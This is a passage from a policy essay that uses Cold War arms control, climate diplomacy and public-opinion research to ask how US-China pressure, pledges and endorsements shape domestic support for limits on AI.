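Richard Pipes, who had led the Team B panel, argued that outside pressure helped reformers. He helped draft a January 1983 presidential directive that made it American policy to encourage change inside the Soviet system. In his 1984 article "Can the Soviet Union Reform?", he predicted that Soviet leaders would reform only when a crisis left them no easier choice, and he wanted the West to deny them easier choices. Russian history gave him good examples. Alexander II freed the serfs after Russia lost the Crimean War, and Nicholas II conceded a parliament after Japan defeated Russia in 1905. On this view, Western pressure could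 help reformers without making them popular, because if the old policies failed, reformers could say they had a better one. Pipes published his prediction a few months before Gorbachev took power, which makes it more impressive than an explanation invented afterwards.

Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives the reformers more credit. Soviet scientists had been discussing arms control with Western colleagues since the 1950s and had proposals ready long before Reagan's military build-up, but they lacked a leader who would listen. Because the Soviet system was so centralised, outsiders struggled to reach the top, but an adviser who did reach a receptive leader could change policy quickly. American hostility made such changes harder because it gave the reformers' opponents an argument. When the United States did not reciprocate Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing, for example,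 Soviet officers could reasonably ask what the halt had achieved.

Jack Snyder made a related argument in "International Leverage on Soviet Domestic Change" (1989) and other articles. Stalin had built up institutions that benefited from a hostile world, especially the military and heavy industry. Leaders who wanted to shift resources to civilians needed calmer relations abroad, because foreign threats gave these institutions a strong case for keeping their share. Snyder argued that a generous response to reform could help reformers, but so could firmness towards expansion. He thought Western resistance to Brezhnev's expansion in the 1970s had helped discredit it.

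Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth doubt that either Western approach mattered as much as Soviet decline. In "Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War" (2000), they point to a decade of slowing growth and to military spending that took perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of national output, several times the American share. The Soviet Union was also largely cut off from the international production networks that were making Western companies more efficient. Any Soviet leader would have faced these problems, and many conservatives saw the need to retrench. On this account, Gorbachev's ideas were popular mostly because the old policy had become too expensive.

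These explanations are hard to separate because the causes affected each other. Western pressure raised the military spending that Brooks and Wohlforth emphasise, and decline made Soviet leaders more willing to listen to the scientists whom Evangelista studied. Looking at one decision in detail makes it easier to see where the explanations differ.

### The decision of February 1987

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered large cuts in nuclear weapons, including the intermediate-range missiles in Europe, but only as a single package with limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Reagan refused. His *National Security Decision Directive 260*, issued afterwards and reproduced by the Office of the Historian, described the package as having "as its focus killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative".

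Four months later, on 28 February 1987, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would drop the condition and sign a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed it that December. Why did he change his mind at that point?

If pressure caused the concession, the concession should have come as the pressure grew, and the people arguing for it should have been those most afraid of losing the arms race. The outcome fits this explanation well, since Reagan got the treaty and kept his missile defence plan. According to History News Network, documents from the National Security Archive, an American research institute that collects declassified records, show that the concession was the first of several the Soviet Union made to American demands. It later agreed to scrap the Oka, which Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to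 INF*, count among the Soviet military's most advanced systems.

The timing fits less well. By February 1987 missile defence was becoming less of a threat. The Democrats had just taken control of the Senate, Congress had cut the programme's budget, and the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales had weakened Reagan. Soviet scientists had also been telling their leaders that they could defeat such a shield for much less than it would cost to build. Gorbachev seems to have dropped the condition partly because he was less worried about missile defence. Pressure from the American missiles in West Germany better explains why he wanted this treaty, since some of them could reach Soviet territory within minutes. But the first of these had arrived in late 1983, so they don't explain why he acted in 1987.

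Ordinary reassurance explains Gorbachev's announcement even less well, because Washington was offering hardly any. In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded the limits of the SALT II treaty, which it had until then observed without ratifying. The Soviet Union ended its moratorium on nuclear tests on 26 February 1987, two days before the announcement. The moratorium's failure may even have made Gorbachev keener to find an initiative the Americans would accept.

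Evangelista's account of advisers with foreign contacts fits better. In mid-February the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had released from internal exile two months earlier, told an international forum in Moscow that the package should be untied. He thought the Soviet Union could easily overcome an American missile shield. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, made the same proposal to him in a long memorandum. Yakovlev had studied in New York and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. His memorandum was about a visit that month by a group of prominent Americans, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance.

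The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) considers this memorandum the most powerful argument for untying the package. It finds it surprising that Yakovlev argued mainly from domestic politics rather than from Soviet security or the missile defence plan. An earlier Archive collection (2005) describes him as arguing that separate agreements would serve Soviet interests. One would not expect these arguments from a man whom American weapons had frightened into a concession. But the Soviet leadership discussed the proposal the next day, so Yakovlev may have been supplying reasons for something Gorbachev already meant to do.

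Brooks and Wohlforth would expect conservatives to support the decision too, and some did. Notes of the leadership's meeting on 26 February record support from Yegor Ligachev, who later became a leading critic of Gorbachev's reforms. His support is evidence against seeing the decision as a victory of reformers over hardliners. Economic decline explains why so few people in Moscow objected to a retreat, but it cannot explain the timing or the choice of this particular retreat. The Soviet economy was in much the same condition in October, when Gorbachev had insisted on the package, and scrapping these missiles would not save much money.

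The evidence from this decision therefore favours an explanation that combines outside pressure with domestic causes. American missiles in Europe gave the Soviet leadership a reason to want a treaty, and economic trouble made conservatives willing to accept one. Advisers such as Yakovlev worked out which condition to drop and argued for dropping it when Gorbachev needed a success. Pipes is right that Reagan's refusal to give up missile defence did not prevent a treaty. But his argument also requires that the refusal strengthened the reformers, and the best evidence of what they argued that month deals with other matters.

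### Do China's advisers and regulators have the same advantages?

In Japan and the Soviet Union, outside pressure helped most when people who could influence the decision already wanted the change, and when the change also solved a problem their leaders recognised. Pressure also works better when accepting the demand seems likely to settle the matter. When it doesn't, reformers quickly lose their case, as they did in the semiconductor dispute.

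China largely meets the first condition, because advisers such as Xue Lan and Andrew Yao already have access to leaders. Evangelista's point about centralised systems is encouraging for them, since one receptive leader could adopt their proposals quickly, but it also means they depend heavily on Xi. Gorbachev was looking for new ideas about security when Yakovlev wrote to him, but outsiders cannot tell whether Xi is looking for new ideas about AI.

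Whether China meets the second condition depends on what the Americans ask for. A proposal to test whether models help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons would offer Chinese regulators a solution to a problem their standards committee, TC260, has already named. A demand that China slow its AI development would not, because Xi has described AI as an engine of growth. That demand would be closer to the American attack on the *keiretsu*, which had hardly any supporters and threatened something Japanese leaders valued.

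American negotiators might bring new groups into a Chinese decision by choosing whom to send to talks, though they could not do it by appealing to consumers at press conferences. If the American side of the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 included engineers who test models, Beijing would have a reason to send people who understood the tests, some of whom would probably be safety advocates. If Washington sent only trade and security officials, China's trade and security officials would be their natural counterparts.

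China fails the third condition badly. The United States is its main rival, and a Chinese official who hears an American call for restraint also knows about the chip export controls. Like the people in the currency experiment, that official can easily conclude that the policy would mostly benefit Americans. An adviser who supports the policy would then have to show that China would want it even if the United States had never asked.

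Documents that China writes for foreigners could help reformers at home. The China AI Safety and Development Association exists largely to represent the country abroad, and sceptics can fairly say that much of what Chinese institutions publish for foreign audiences is for show. People said the same of the Maekawa reports in Japan. But if Beijing publishes a commitment to keep AI under human control, an adviser can later quote it without mentioning the Americans. Japanese reformers needed more than ten years to win their argument that way.

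## Conditional support: "they will not act" in climate policy and in surveys on AI

A foreign demand can fail because listeners think the change would help only the foreigners. Safety advocates in both countries also meet a simpler objection, which is that the foreigners will not accept the limit themselves. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Restraint is costly.
2. It is worth the cost only if the rival joins.
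3. The rival will not join.
4. Therefore we should not act.

Support for restraint is conditional when it depends on the rival joining in. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race narrative in American politics, quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". Democrats use similar language, as do companies when they lobby. The paper concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulating AI.

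A Chinese statement can mainly change Americans' minds about whether China will join in limiting AI. It may also make them expect to lose a little less from a limit, because part of the expected loss is the business or military advantage that a rival without limits would gain. But no foreign statement can show that a limit is worth adopting alone, since that depends on what the limit does at home.

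In the earlier example, Bloc C would support the limit only if it put the chance of the rival reciprocating above 0.6. If the limit also prevented accidents at home, a benefit worth 3 whatever the rival did, that threshold would fall to 0.3. An advocate who could demonstrate this benefit would do more to win the bloc's support than most foreign speeches would.

The conclusion also does not follow, because a government that thinks restraint works only when both countries accept it could offer to act on that condition instead of refusing. One way to test whether people sincerely hold the argument is therefore to see what they do when the rival acts. Climate politics allows this test, because China refused any limit on its emissions in 1997 but promised in 2020 to become carbon neutral.

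### Kyoto and the Senate

In 1997 governments were preparing to negotiate a treaty in Kyoto, Japan, that would limit greenhouse gas emissions only in developed countries, and China counted as a developing country. On 25 July the US Senate voted 95 to 0, with five not voting, for a resolution about the treaty, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

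The nonbinding Byrd-Hagel resolution advised the president against any agreement that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. China could have met the first condition, but no Chinese promise could have satisfied a senator who thought that cutting emissions would itself harm the economy.

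Senators soon disagreed about what they had voted for. After President Clinton set out his negotiating position that autumn, one senator insisted that the Senate's support was "contingent upon China, Mexico, India, Brazil" and some 130 other countries accepting specific limits. Another argued that Clinton's plan met the condition, because the resolution let developing countries make their commitments in a separate agreement. Both speeches are on govinfo, the US government's document site.

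The Clinton administration adopted much the same condition. *Warming issues* (Crow, 1998) reports that the chief American negotiator, Stuart Eizenstat, told senators that China would be the world's largest emitter by 2015, and that the administration again pledged not to sign until developing countries agreed to cut. It did sign that November but never sent the treaty to the Senate. President George W. Bush abandoned Kyoto in 2001, complaining that it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would hurt the economy.

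Todd Stern worked on the Kyoto treaty in the Clinton White House and later became President Obama's climate envoy. In the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019), he called the treaty "dead on arrival" in the United States and said China was always the developing country that worried Congress most. But he also said there would still have been "tons of opposition to the whole idea" without the China problem. He thought that if there had been 67 Democratic senators, they would probably have approved Kyoto even with China exempt, although they would have found it hard to defend.

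If Stern is right, the 95 to 0 vote greatly overstates how many senators were waiting for China to act. Whatever China did, many Republicans would have opposed the treaty and many Democrats could have supported it. The China argument was useful because both groups could endorse it. It also forced the treaty's supporters to explain why a fast-growing rival should be exempt, which is hard to do in an election.

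### What opponents said after China moved

By 2008 China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter. Before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted that China "now out-emits the U.S." It urged the United States not to ratify any new agreement that broke the 1997 conditions, as with Kyoto.

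Near the end of that summit, Obama and his secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, walked unannounced into a meeting between the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Stern, who was with them, recalled that they left with China's agreement to submit its commitments to the United Nations climate body and to accept some international review of its reports. American negotiators had wanted both concessions because they needed to show that China was taking part on terms others could check.

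The bigger change came in November 2014, when Obama and Xi announced their countries' new climate targets together in Beijing. One of Stern's staff had suggested the joint announcement early that year. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would want to appear with the United States, because China usually negotiated alongside other developing countries. The two governments kept the talks secret until the announcement. Obama promised to cut American emissions by 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi said that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030.

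American advocates used the announcement at once. Perciasepe (2014), in *Bob Perciasepe's statement on US-China climate announcement*, admitted that the targets were less ambitious than many had hoped but stressed that the two largest emitters were "stepping up together". After the announcement, nobody could say that China refused to make any commitment.

Opponents adapted their argument. Mitch McConnell, the Senate's Republican leader, said the deal required China "to do nothing at all for 16 years". A year later the Senate voted 52 to 46 to block Obama's limits on emissions from power plants, and Obama vetoed the measure. When Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he complained that China could do whatever it wanted for 13 years. Both men got their numbers by counting the years to 2030, the distant deadline in China's own pledge.

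In September 2020, six weeks before the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was due to take effect, Xi told the United Nations that China would become carbon neutral before 2060. He asked for nothing in return. Trump had attacked China's emissions at the same UN session. Biden rejoined the agreement in 2021, but in January 2025 Trump ordered another withdrawal, saying that the United States would not sabotage its industries "while China pollutes with impunity".

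Over these years opponents went from saying that China was exempt, to saying it had promised too little, to saying nobody would hold it to its promises. This suggests that China's conduct did not decide their position. They still had a point, because Chinese emissions kept rising for most of the decade after 2014, as the pledge allowed. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern himself said that China now accounts for about 30 per cent of the world's emissions, more than all other developing countries together. A sincere conditional supporter could reasonably have concluded from those emissions that China had not yet joined.

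The 2014 announcement probably had more influence in other countries than in Congress. Stern, who negotiated it, considers it the most important single event on the way to Paris because it persuaded other governments that a global agreement was possible. More than 180 countries had submitted targets by the time the Paris conference opened. Stern's role gives him some reason to rate the announcement highly, and the published description of his memoir, *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement*, also features the secret deal prominently. Obama joined the Paris agreement without asking the Senate to approve it, so it did not need the 67 Senate votes that Kyoto would have required.

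### How Chinese officials used American commitments

Stern's counterpart was Xie Zhenhua, a vice chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission, the agency that writes China's five-year plans. Xie handled both climate diplomacy and climate policy at home, so he could connect a promise to Washington with decisions about Chinese industry. In an interview after the 2014 announcement, he presented the deal as a way to promote industrial upgrading, according to a summary in Caixin's *Xie Zhenhua Lays Out Benefits of the China-U.S. Climate Deal* (2024).

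He had good domestic reasons to offer. China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021) treats changing priorities at home as a reason for both countries to cooperate. Stern, who visited every year, has photographs taken outside his Beijing hotel in which the other side of the street is barely visible through the pollution. Burning less coal would help reduce that pollution whether or not the Americans did anything.

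Little is publicly known about what Xie and his colleagues told the leadership in private, but the American withdrawals give some indirect evidence. If China's support for climate action had depended on American action, it should have weakened in 2017. But China stayed in the Paris agreement and then set a more ambitious goal while the United States was leaving. Xi has often said that China acts on climate because it wants to, not because others ask. American commitments therefore seem to have affected the timing and form of China's 2014 pledge more than the underlying policy. They probably made it easier for Xie to argue that China could accept a public target without giving in to the rich countries.

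### How conditional the public is

Climate surveys offer little evidence that voters demand the China argument, though politicians who use it often imply that they do. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, analysed polls from 26 countries. One was a World Bank poll from before the Copenhagen summit, which asked people in 16 countries whether their country should limit its emissions if the others reached an agreement, and whether it should do so if they did not.

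| Own country should act | United States | China | Average of 16 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever others do | 73% | 96% | 86% |
| Only if others act | 12% | 2% | 8% |
| Only if others do not | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| In neither case | 13% | 0% | 4% |

The question about acting alone used the phrase "a responsibility", which may have encouraged people to say yes. But a more neutral poll in the United States and 12 European countries gave similar results, with an average of 79 per cent wanting to do as much as possible even if others did less. In nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013, about 80 per cent wanted to cut emissions regardless of other countries. Only 9 per cent said that developing countries such as China had to cut too, which was the condition all 95 senators had voted for.

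Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do under five scenarios for other countries' use of fossil fuels. They scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they made small cuts and above 70 if they made large ones. If other countries burned more, the average stayed about the same as if they had changed nothing. The respondents came from an online service whose users are more liberal than most Americans, but the pattern also held among Republicans, who were slightly more likely than Democrats to follow other countries consistently.

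The same respondents did want to punish a country that broke its word. When they read about one that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used much more, only 3 per cent thought the United States should respond by using more itself, but 37 per cent wanted to cut off trade. The share who wanted to cut off trade was 51 per cent among those who read that the country had signed a treaty. Many Americans would apparently keep their own limit and punish a cheat by other means. On AI, Senator Banks's combination of oversight at home and chip controls against China is close to this.

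Inside Science reported that Thomas Bernauer, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, and Robert Gampfer surveyed about 1,200 people in each of the United States and India to see whether voters cared as much about a "level playing field" as politicians do. They found very little sign that other countries' actions changed people's views. For *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States. Respondents cared about other countries' contributions when they judged the design of an agreement, but they mostly did not want to give up when others failed to deliver. *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer 2022), based on later experiments in the same two countries, found that foreign cuts raised support for action at home. The response to foreign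 increases depended on which country was responsible and on what the respondents' own country had done before.

These results show that public support for climate policy depends less on what other countries do than politicians assume. Other countries' actions still matter somewhat. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain about a carbon tax. Support was 53 per cent if their country acted alone and 59 per cent if other major economies taxed carbon too. The difference is modest, but it could give a majority to a policy on which the public would otherwise be evenly split.

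High costs may also make people's support more conditional. Liam Beiser-McGrath, who worked with Bernauer on the studies in China and the United States, told the LSE in *Does international action affect domestic public opinion on climate change policy* that people would accept a higher carbon tax only if other industrialised countries introduced one at the same time. It is easier to support "action" regardless of what other countries do than to support a particular tax on the same terms.

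### What a foreign pledge achieves

Most of these studies described what other countries did. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) came closer to testing the effect of what a foreign government says. It surveyed more than 10,000 people in ten countries, including the United States and China, in October 2021. Each person first chose how much their own country should promise to cut emissions by 2030. Later they read that a foreign country had made a pledge, and chose again.

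The researchers set the foreign pledge relative to each person's first answer. Someone who had chosen 40 per cent might read that China would cut by 30, 40 or 50 per cent whatever others did, or that it would cut by 40 per cent and add another 10 if others agreed to the same. Only an unconditional pledge above the first answer made people want larger cuts from their own country, and the increase was slight. An offer to do more if others did had no such effect. Pledges below a person's first answer lowered the cut that person wanted. Whether people thought the foreign country resembled their own made no consistent difference.

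The fall after weak pledges seems to contradict Tingley and Tomz, who found that bad news from abroad did little harm. It may have happened because people who have just picked a number tend to move towards the next number they see. If so, the same tendency may explain part of the small rise after ambitious pledges.

This is awkward for diplomats, who like to offer restraint only if the rival reciprocates. Such an offer protects the country that makes it, but foreigners may take it as a sign that the country doesn't much want to act. Aklin and colleagues found that conditions are more popular at home. Respondents had read that a pledge of 30 per cent was necessary. When their own country's most ambitious pledges went well above that, they preferred the last part to depend on other countries. A conditional offer from Beijing might therefore please Chinese listeners while doing little for American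 advocates.

A foreign statement could also work indirectly, by giving a leader a reason to make a promise at home. *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz 2019) reports an experiment with 2,230 Americans. Some read that a future US government had joined the Paris agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent, and others read that it had refused. Support for making the cut, at a cost of $32 a month per household, was 78 per cent with the pledge and 64 per cent without. The pledge by the respondents' own government thus raised support by 14 points, more than other countries' taxes did in the European experiment. If Xi's willingness to appear with Obama in 2014 made Obama readier to set a target, it may have helped American advocates more than anything Xi said to Americans directly.

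American climate policy stalled for a long time, although most people say they want action even if other countries do not act. Tingley and Tomz suggest that interest groups may have blocked it, or that leaders may have been holding out for foreign concessions. In either case, advocates who publicly rebut the argument that China will not act may be addressing people who were not making it.

### Surveys on AI

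*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports an early test of the race narrative, from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. In one experiment, all respondents read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read an argument for staying ahead of China, some a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and some an appeal to common humanity. Most of the messages had little effect, but the warning about war reduced support for spending more on military AI. On average, respondents leaned towards both military investment and cooperation with China, and many saw no conflict between the two.

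The argument for staying ahead came from leaders in the US military and technology industry, while the cautionary messages drew on figures such as Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. None of the messages came from China, so the experiment shows how Americans respond to other people's descriptions of a race, not how they would respond if China proposed to slow it down.

The largest recent comparison has the same limit. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between paired hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

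People in all seven countries supported regulating AI. Across the whole sample, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first. This preference was strong in the United States, but in China it was too small to be statistically significant. Respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans showed no clear preference.

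A preference for national rules can mean different things, so it is not necessarily bad news for an agreement between the two powers. One Chinese respondent might distrust any rules that Americans helped to write. Another might support safeguards unconditionally and want China to adopt them at once, without waiting for other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether people would change their minds if the rival acted, so their results cannot separate these two views.

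Respondents with high incomes, more education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Because such people are more likely to influence policy, public support may overstate how easily a limit would win approval, as it did on climate.

A more direct test could use Aklin and colleagues' design. Researchers would ask Americans what limits they wanted on AI, then tell some of them that China had adopted a stricter limit, others that it had offered to adopt one if the United States did too, and others that it had refused. The same experiment in China, with American pledges, would show whether Chinese respondents' support for limits on AI is as unconditional as their support for climate policy.

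### Why AI may differ from climate

The losses from restraint are harder to estimate for AI than for climate policy. Someone who supports a carbon tax can picture a higher energy bill. Slowing AI might mean giving up medicines, income or military strength that nobody can yet measure, so hawks can describe the loss as almost unlimited. Some industries also profit from climate restraint. China leads the world in solar panels, wind power and batteries, and a country that burns less coal may sell more of these. No comparably large industry profits when companies build less powerful AI.

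Checking a rival's compliance is also harder for AI than for emissions. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use and satellite data, but China still resisted international review until Copenhagen. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or running a shopping website. A conditional supporter who would accept a Chinese promise on coal might therefore want inspections before accepting one on AI.

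Climate and AI may differ most in what a country gains by refusing to hold back. If China delays its emissions cuts by five years, the climate gets worse for everyone, but China does not gain lasting power over the United States. People who accept the race narrative think a five-year lead in AI could give China that power, especially if AI systems help to build their successors. They fear that American restraint without China would be dangerous as well as wasted. Even Americans who would ignore Chinese pollution might therefore react to news that China was pulling ahead in AI.

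For some safeguards, though, the case for acting alone is stronger on AI than on climate. A country pays nearly all the cost of cutting its emissions but shares the benefit with the whole world. It keeps much more of the benefit from testing its own models before release, because criminals could use a dangerous model to attack its hospitals or make a pathogen that infects its people. People may reasonably support such tests whatever China does, and still want a Chinese commitment before they accept a cap on how powerful models can become. Survey questions about "regulating AI" in general will not separate support for tests from support for a cap.

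## Guilt by association: when a rival's approval harms advocates

An advocate who wants to rebut the claim that China will never accept a limit on AI needs evidence from China, and Chinese scientists and officials are the obvious people to ask. But asking them carries a risk. Guilt by association is the loss of standing that people suffer because their position matches a rival government's, or because that government praises it. It can start in four ways:

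- The rival praises an advocate, who may not have wanted the praise and cannot stop it.
- An advocate openly shares a platform with the rival's experts.
- The rival secretly amplifies the cause, usually without the advocate knowing.
- Opponents allege a link, whether or not one exists.

Opponents gain by blurring these together, since proof that a rival ran false accounts can sound like proof that it controls a senator.

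A rival's approval is sometimes a fair reason for suspicion, as American demands were for Chinese listeners in the currency experiment. Americans would have reason to be suspicious if China praised a plan under which only the United States stopped building data centres. Chinese praise for a treaty that bound both countries would be a much weaker reason, because any treaty needs the approval of both governments.

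### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, started it with a published appeal in April 1980. On 12 June 1982 at least half a million people marched for disarmament in New York.

In October 1982, Reagan told an audience in Ohio that "some who want the weakening of America" were manipulating the nuclear freeze movement's honest supporters. At a press conference on 11 November, a reporter asked him for evidence of foreign involvement. Reagan said there was plenty and spoke of "foreign agents that were sent to help instigate and help create" the movement, according to White House memos in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). He also said that most of its supporters were sincere, and separately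 argued that a freeze would weaken the American case for reductions because the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear weapons.

The Christian Science Monitor published Forsberg's reply in *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. She thought Reagan had relied mainly on Barron's *Reader's Digest* article, *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, and she answered its three specific allegations. The campaign had held its founding conference a month after Brezhnev mentioned a freeze in a speech, but the campaign was nearly a year old by then. Two Soviet guests had spoken at the conference, but the organisers had invited them openly, and the guests were unenthusiastic and urged Americans to ratify SALT II instead. A freeze activist had gone to the first meeting of the US Peace Council, a pro-Soviet group, but he stayed for two hours to make sure his own organisation was not involved. Forsberg called this "guilt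 by association in time".

The House Intelligence Committee heard secret testimony on Soviet involvement in the peace movement in July 1982 and released most of the testimony late that year. Edward O'Malley, who ran the FBI's intelligence division, testified that KGB officers had asked contacts in the movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. Soviet-backed groups had also helped plan the New York march, but O'Malley did not credit them with its large turnout. The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, concluded that there was no evidence that the Soviets directed, managed or manipulated the freeze movement.

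The *Wall Street Journal* disagreed in an editorial preserved in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983). It argued that Communists had helped turn the protest away from the Soviet military build-up and towards American weapons, and that the movement should expel them, as American trade unions once had. This charge was more careful than Reagan's, but it rested largely on the slogans at one march.

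Reagan's staff then narrowed his claim. In January 1983 Kenneth deGraffenreid, a National Security Council official, advised that the president say no more about it. He also drafted a talking point, because he thought O'Malley's testimony supported what he called Reagan's "careful and limited statement that there is influence". But Reagan had said that foreign agents helped create the movement, which O'Malley's testimony did not support. In March the FBI published a 29-page report which found that the Soviet Union had tried to exploit the movement but did not "directly control or manipulate" it.

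The KGB did give covert support elsewhere. Time's *The KGB* reported that Danish intelligence had monitored secret meetings between KGB agents and a peace activist, Arne Petersen. According to Denmark's justice ministry, the KGB promised to help pay for advertisements, signed by well-known Danish artists, that called for a nuclear-free Scandinavia. The artists may have believed what they signed, but opponents could still truthfully say that the KGB had offered to help pay for the advertisements.

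Reagan's accusations did not visibly reduce support for the freeze. On 2 November 1982, a month after his Ohio speech, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had one on the ballot. In December Congress held up money for the MX, a new nuclear missile that Reagan wanted. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the movement and said this was the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapon. The House, which had rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, though Democrats had gained 26 seats in between and amendments had weakened the text. In polls that year, roughly seven in ten Americans still favoured a freeze.

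The organised freeze movement shrank after 1983, but other causes explain this better than the accusations of Soviet manipulation. Reagan had offered his missile defence plan as another way to escape the nuclear threat, journalists lost interest, and in 1984 he easily beat an opponent who supported the freeze. Nobody can say how much larger the movement would have grown without the accusations, but its size probably made them easier to survive. A voter who knew a churchgoing neighbour with a freeze petition had a reason to doubt that the KGB was behind it, whereas few voters today know anyone who campaigns about superintelligence.

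### When Americans listen to foreigners

Foreign voices can also win Americans over. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, few leading American politicians spoke against the war, yet many ordinary Americans opposed it. Hayes and Guardino (2011) argued in *The Influence of Foreign Voices on U.S. Public Opinion* that foreign criticism led many Democrats and independents to oppose the war. They compared more than 1,400 news stories with nine opinion surveys of over 5,700 respondents from the months before the invasion, according to Ithaca College (2011), where Guardino taught.

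Danny Hayes later tested the idea in an experiment on air strikes against Iran, described in the Daily Evergreen's *Influencing viewpoints*. When respondents read that John Boehner, then the Republican Speaker of the House, supported the strikes but the United Nations opposed them, support fell by 12 points. When both approved, it rose by 4 points, to 58 per cent. In this case, foreign disapproval reduced support more than foreign approval increased it.

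These results come from conditions that favour foreign speakers. The people who changed their minds about Iraq were mostly Democrats and independents, who had less reason to trust a Republican president. Democratic leaders were saying little against the war, so foreign critics supplied the missing opposition. Those critics included British, French and United Nations representatives, and were not enemies of the United States (Hayes and Guardino, *Influence from Abroad*, 2013).

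A Chinese professor who speaks to Americans about AI meets the first two conditions reasonably well. Many Americans already worry about AI, and few prominent politicians in either party want to cooperate with China on it. But he fails the third, and we can't tell from the Iraq research how much that matters. Political scientists long neglected persuasion across borders. Mutz (2016) recalled that a 1996 volume she co-edited on political persuasion did not mention it.

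A rival's endorsement could also push listeners in opposite directions. If it made doves 5 points more favourable to a proposal and an equal number of hawks 5 points less favourable, the average effect in a survey would be zero, even though an advocate who needed the hawks' votes would be worse off.

### The Sanders panel

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. Even some Democrats attacked the bill over China. Senator Mark Warner called it "idiocy" that would give China an edge, and Senator John Fetterman called it "China First". Warner made his comment before Sanders held a panel with Chinese scientists, so critics could make the charge without a Chinese guest to point to.

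The panel met at the Capitol on 29 April. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that it lasted about 75 minutes and that the Chinese speakers joined online. They were Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, also took part.

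In the transcript published in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that nobody had scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence safe and that the world was not ready for it. Xue called the idea of a race between the two countries "inaccurate" and proposed "safe zones" where they could work together on safety standards and protocols. He also said that China's rules had supported its AI development "in a balanced way", a favourable account of his own government's policy. Neither man mentioned American data centres.

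The attacks began before the event. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of inviting foreigners to tell the United States how to regulate AI. He compared it to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's late socialist president, according to Domino Theory. Townhall's column *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) accused him of waving "the Flag of AI Surrender", and The Daily Wire wrote of "Sanders and his Chinese allies". The *Washington Post* editorial board headlined its criticism "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous".

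Nathan Leamer, who heads the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote that Sanders had let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" into his "anti innovation party". He also shared a post accusing the senator of endorsing surrender to China. The newsletter NonZero traced the group's backing to Leading the Future, a political fund whose supporters include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm.

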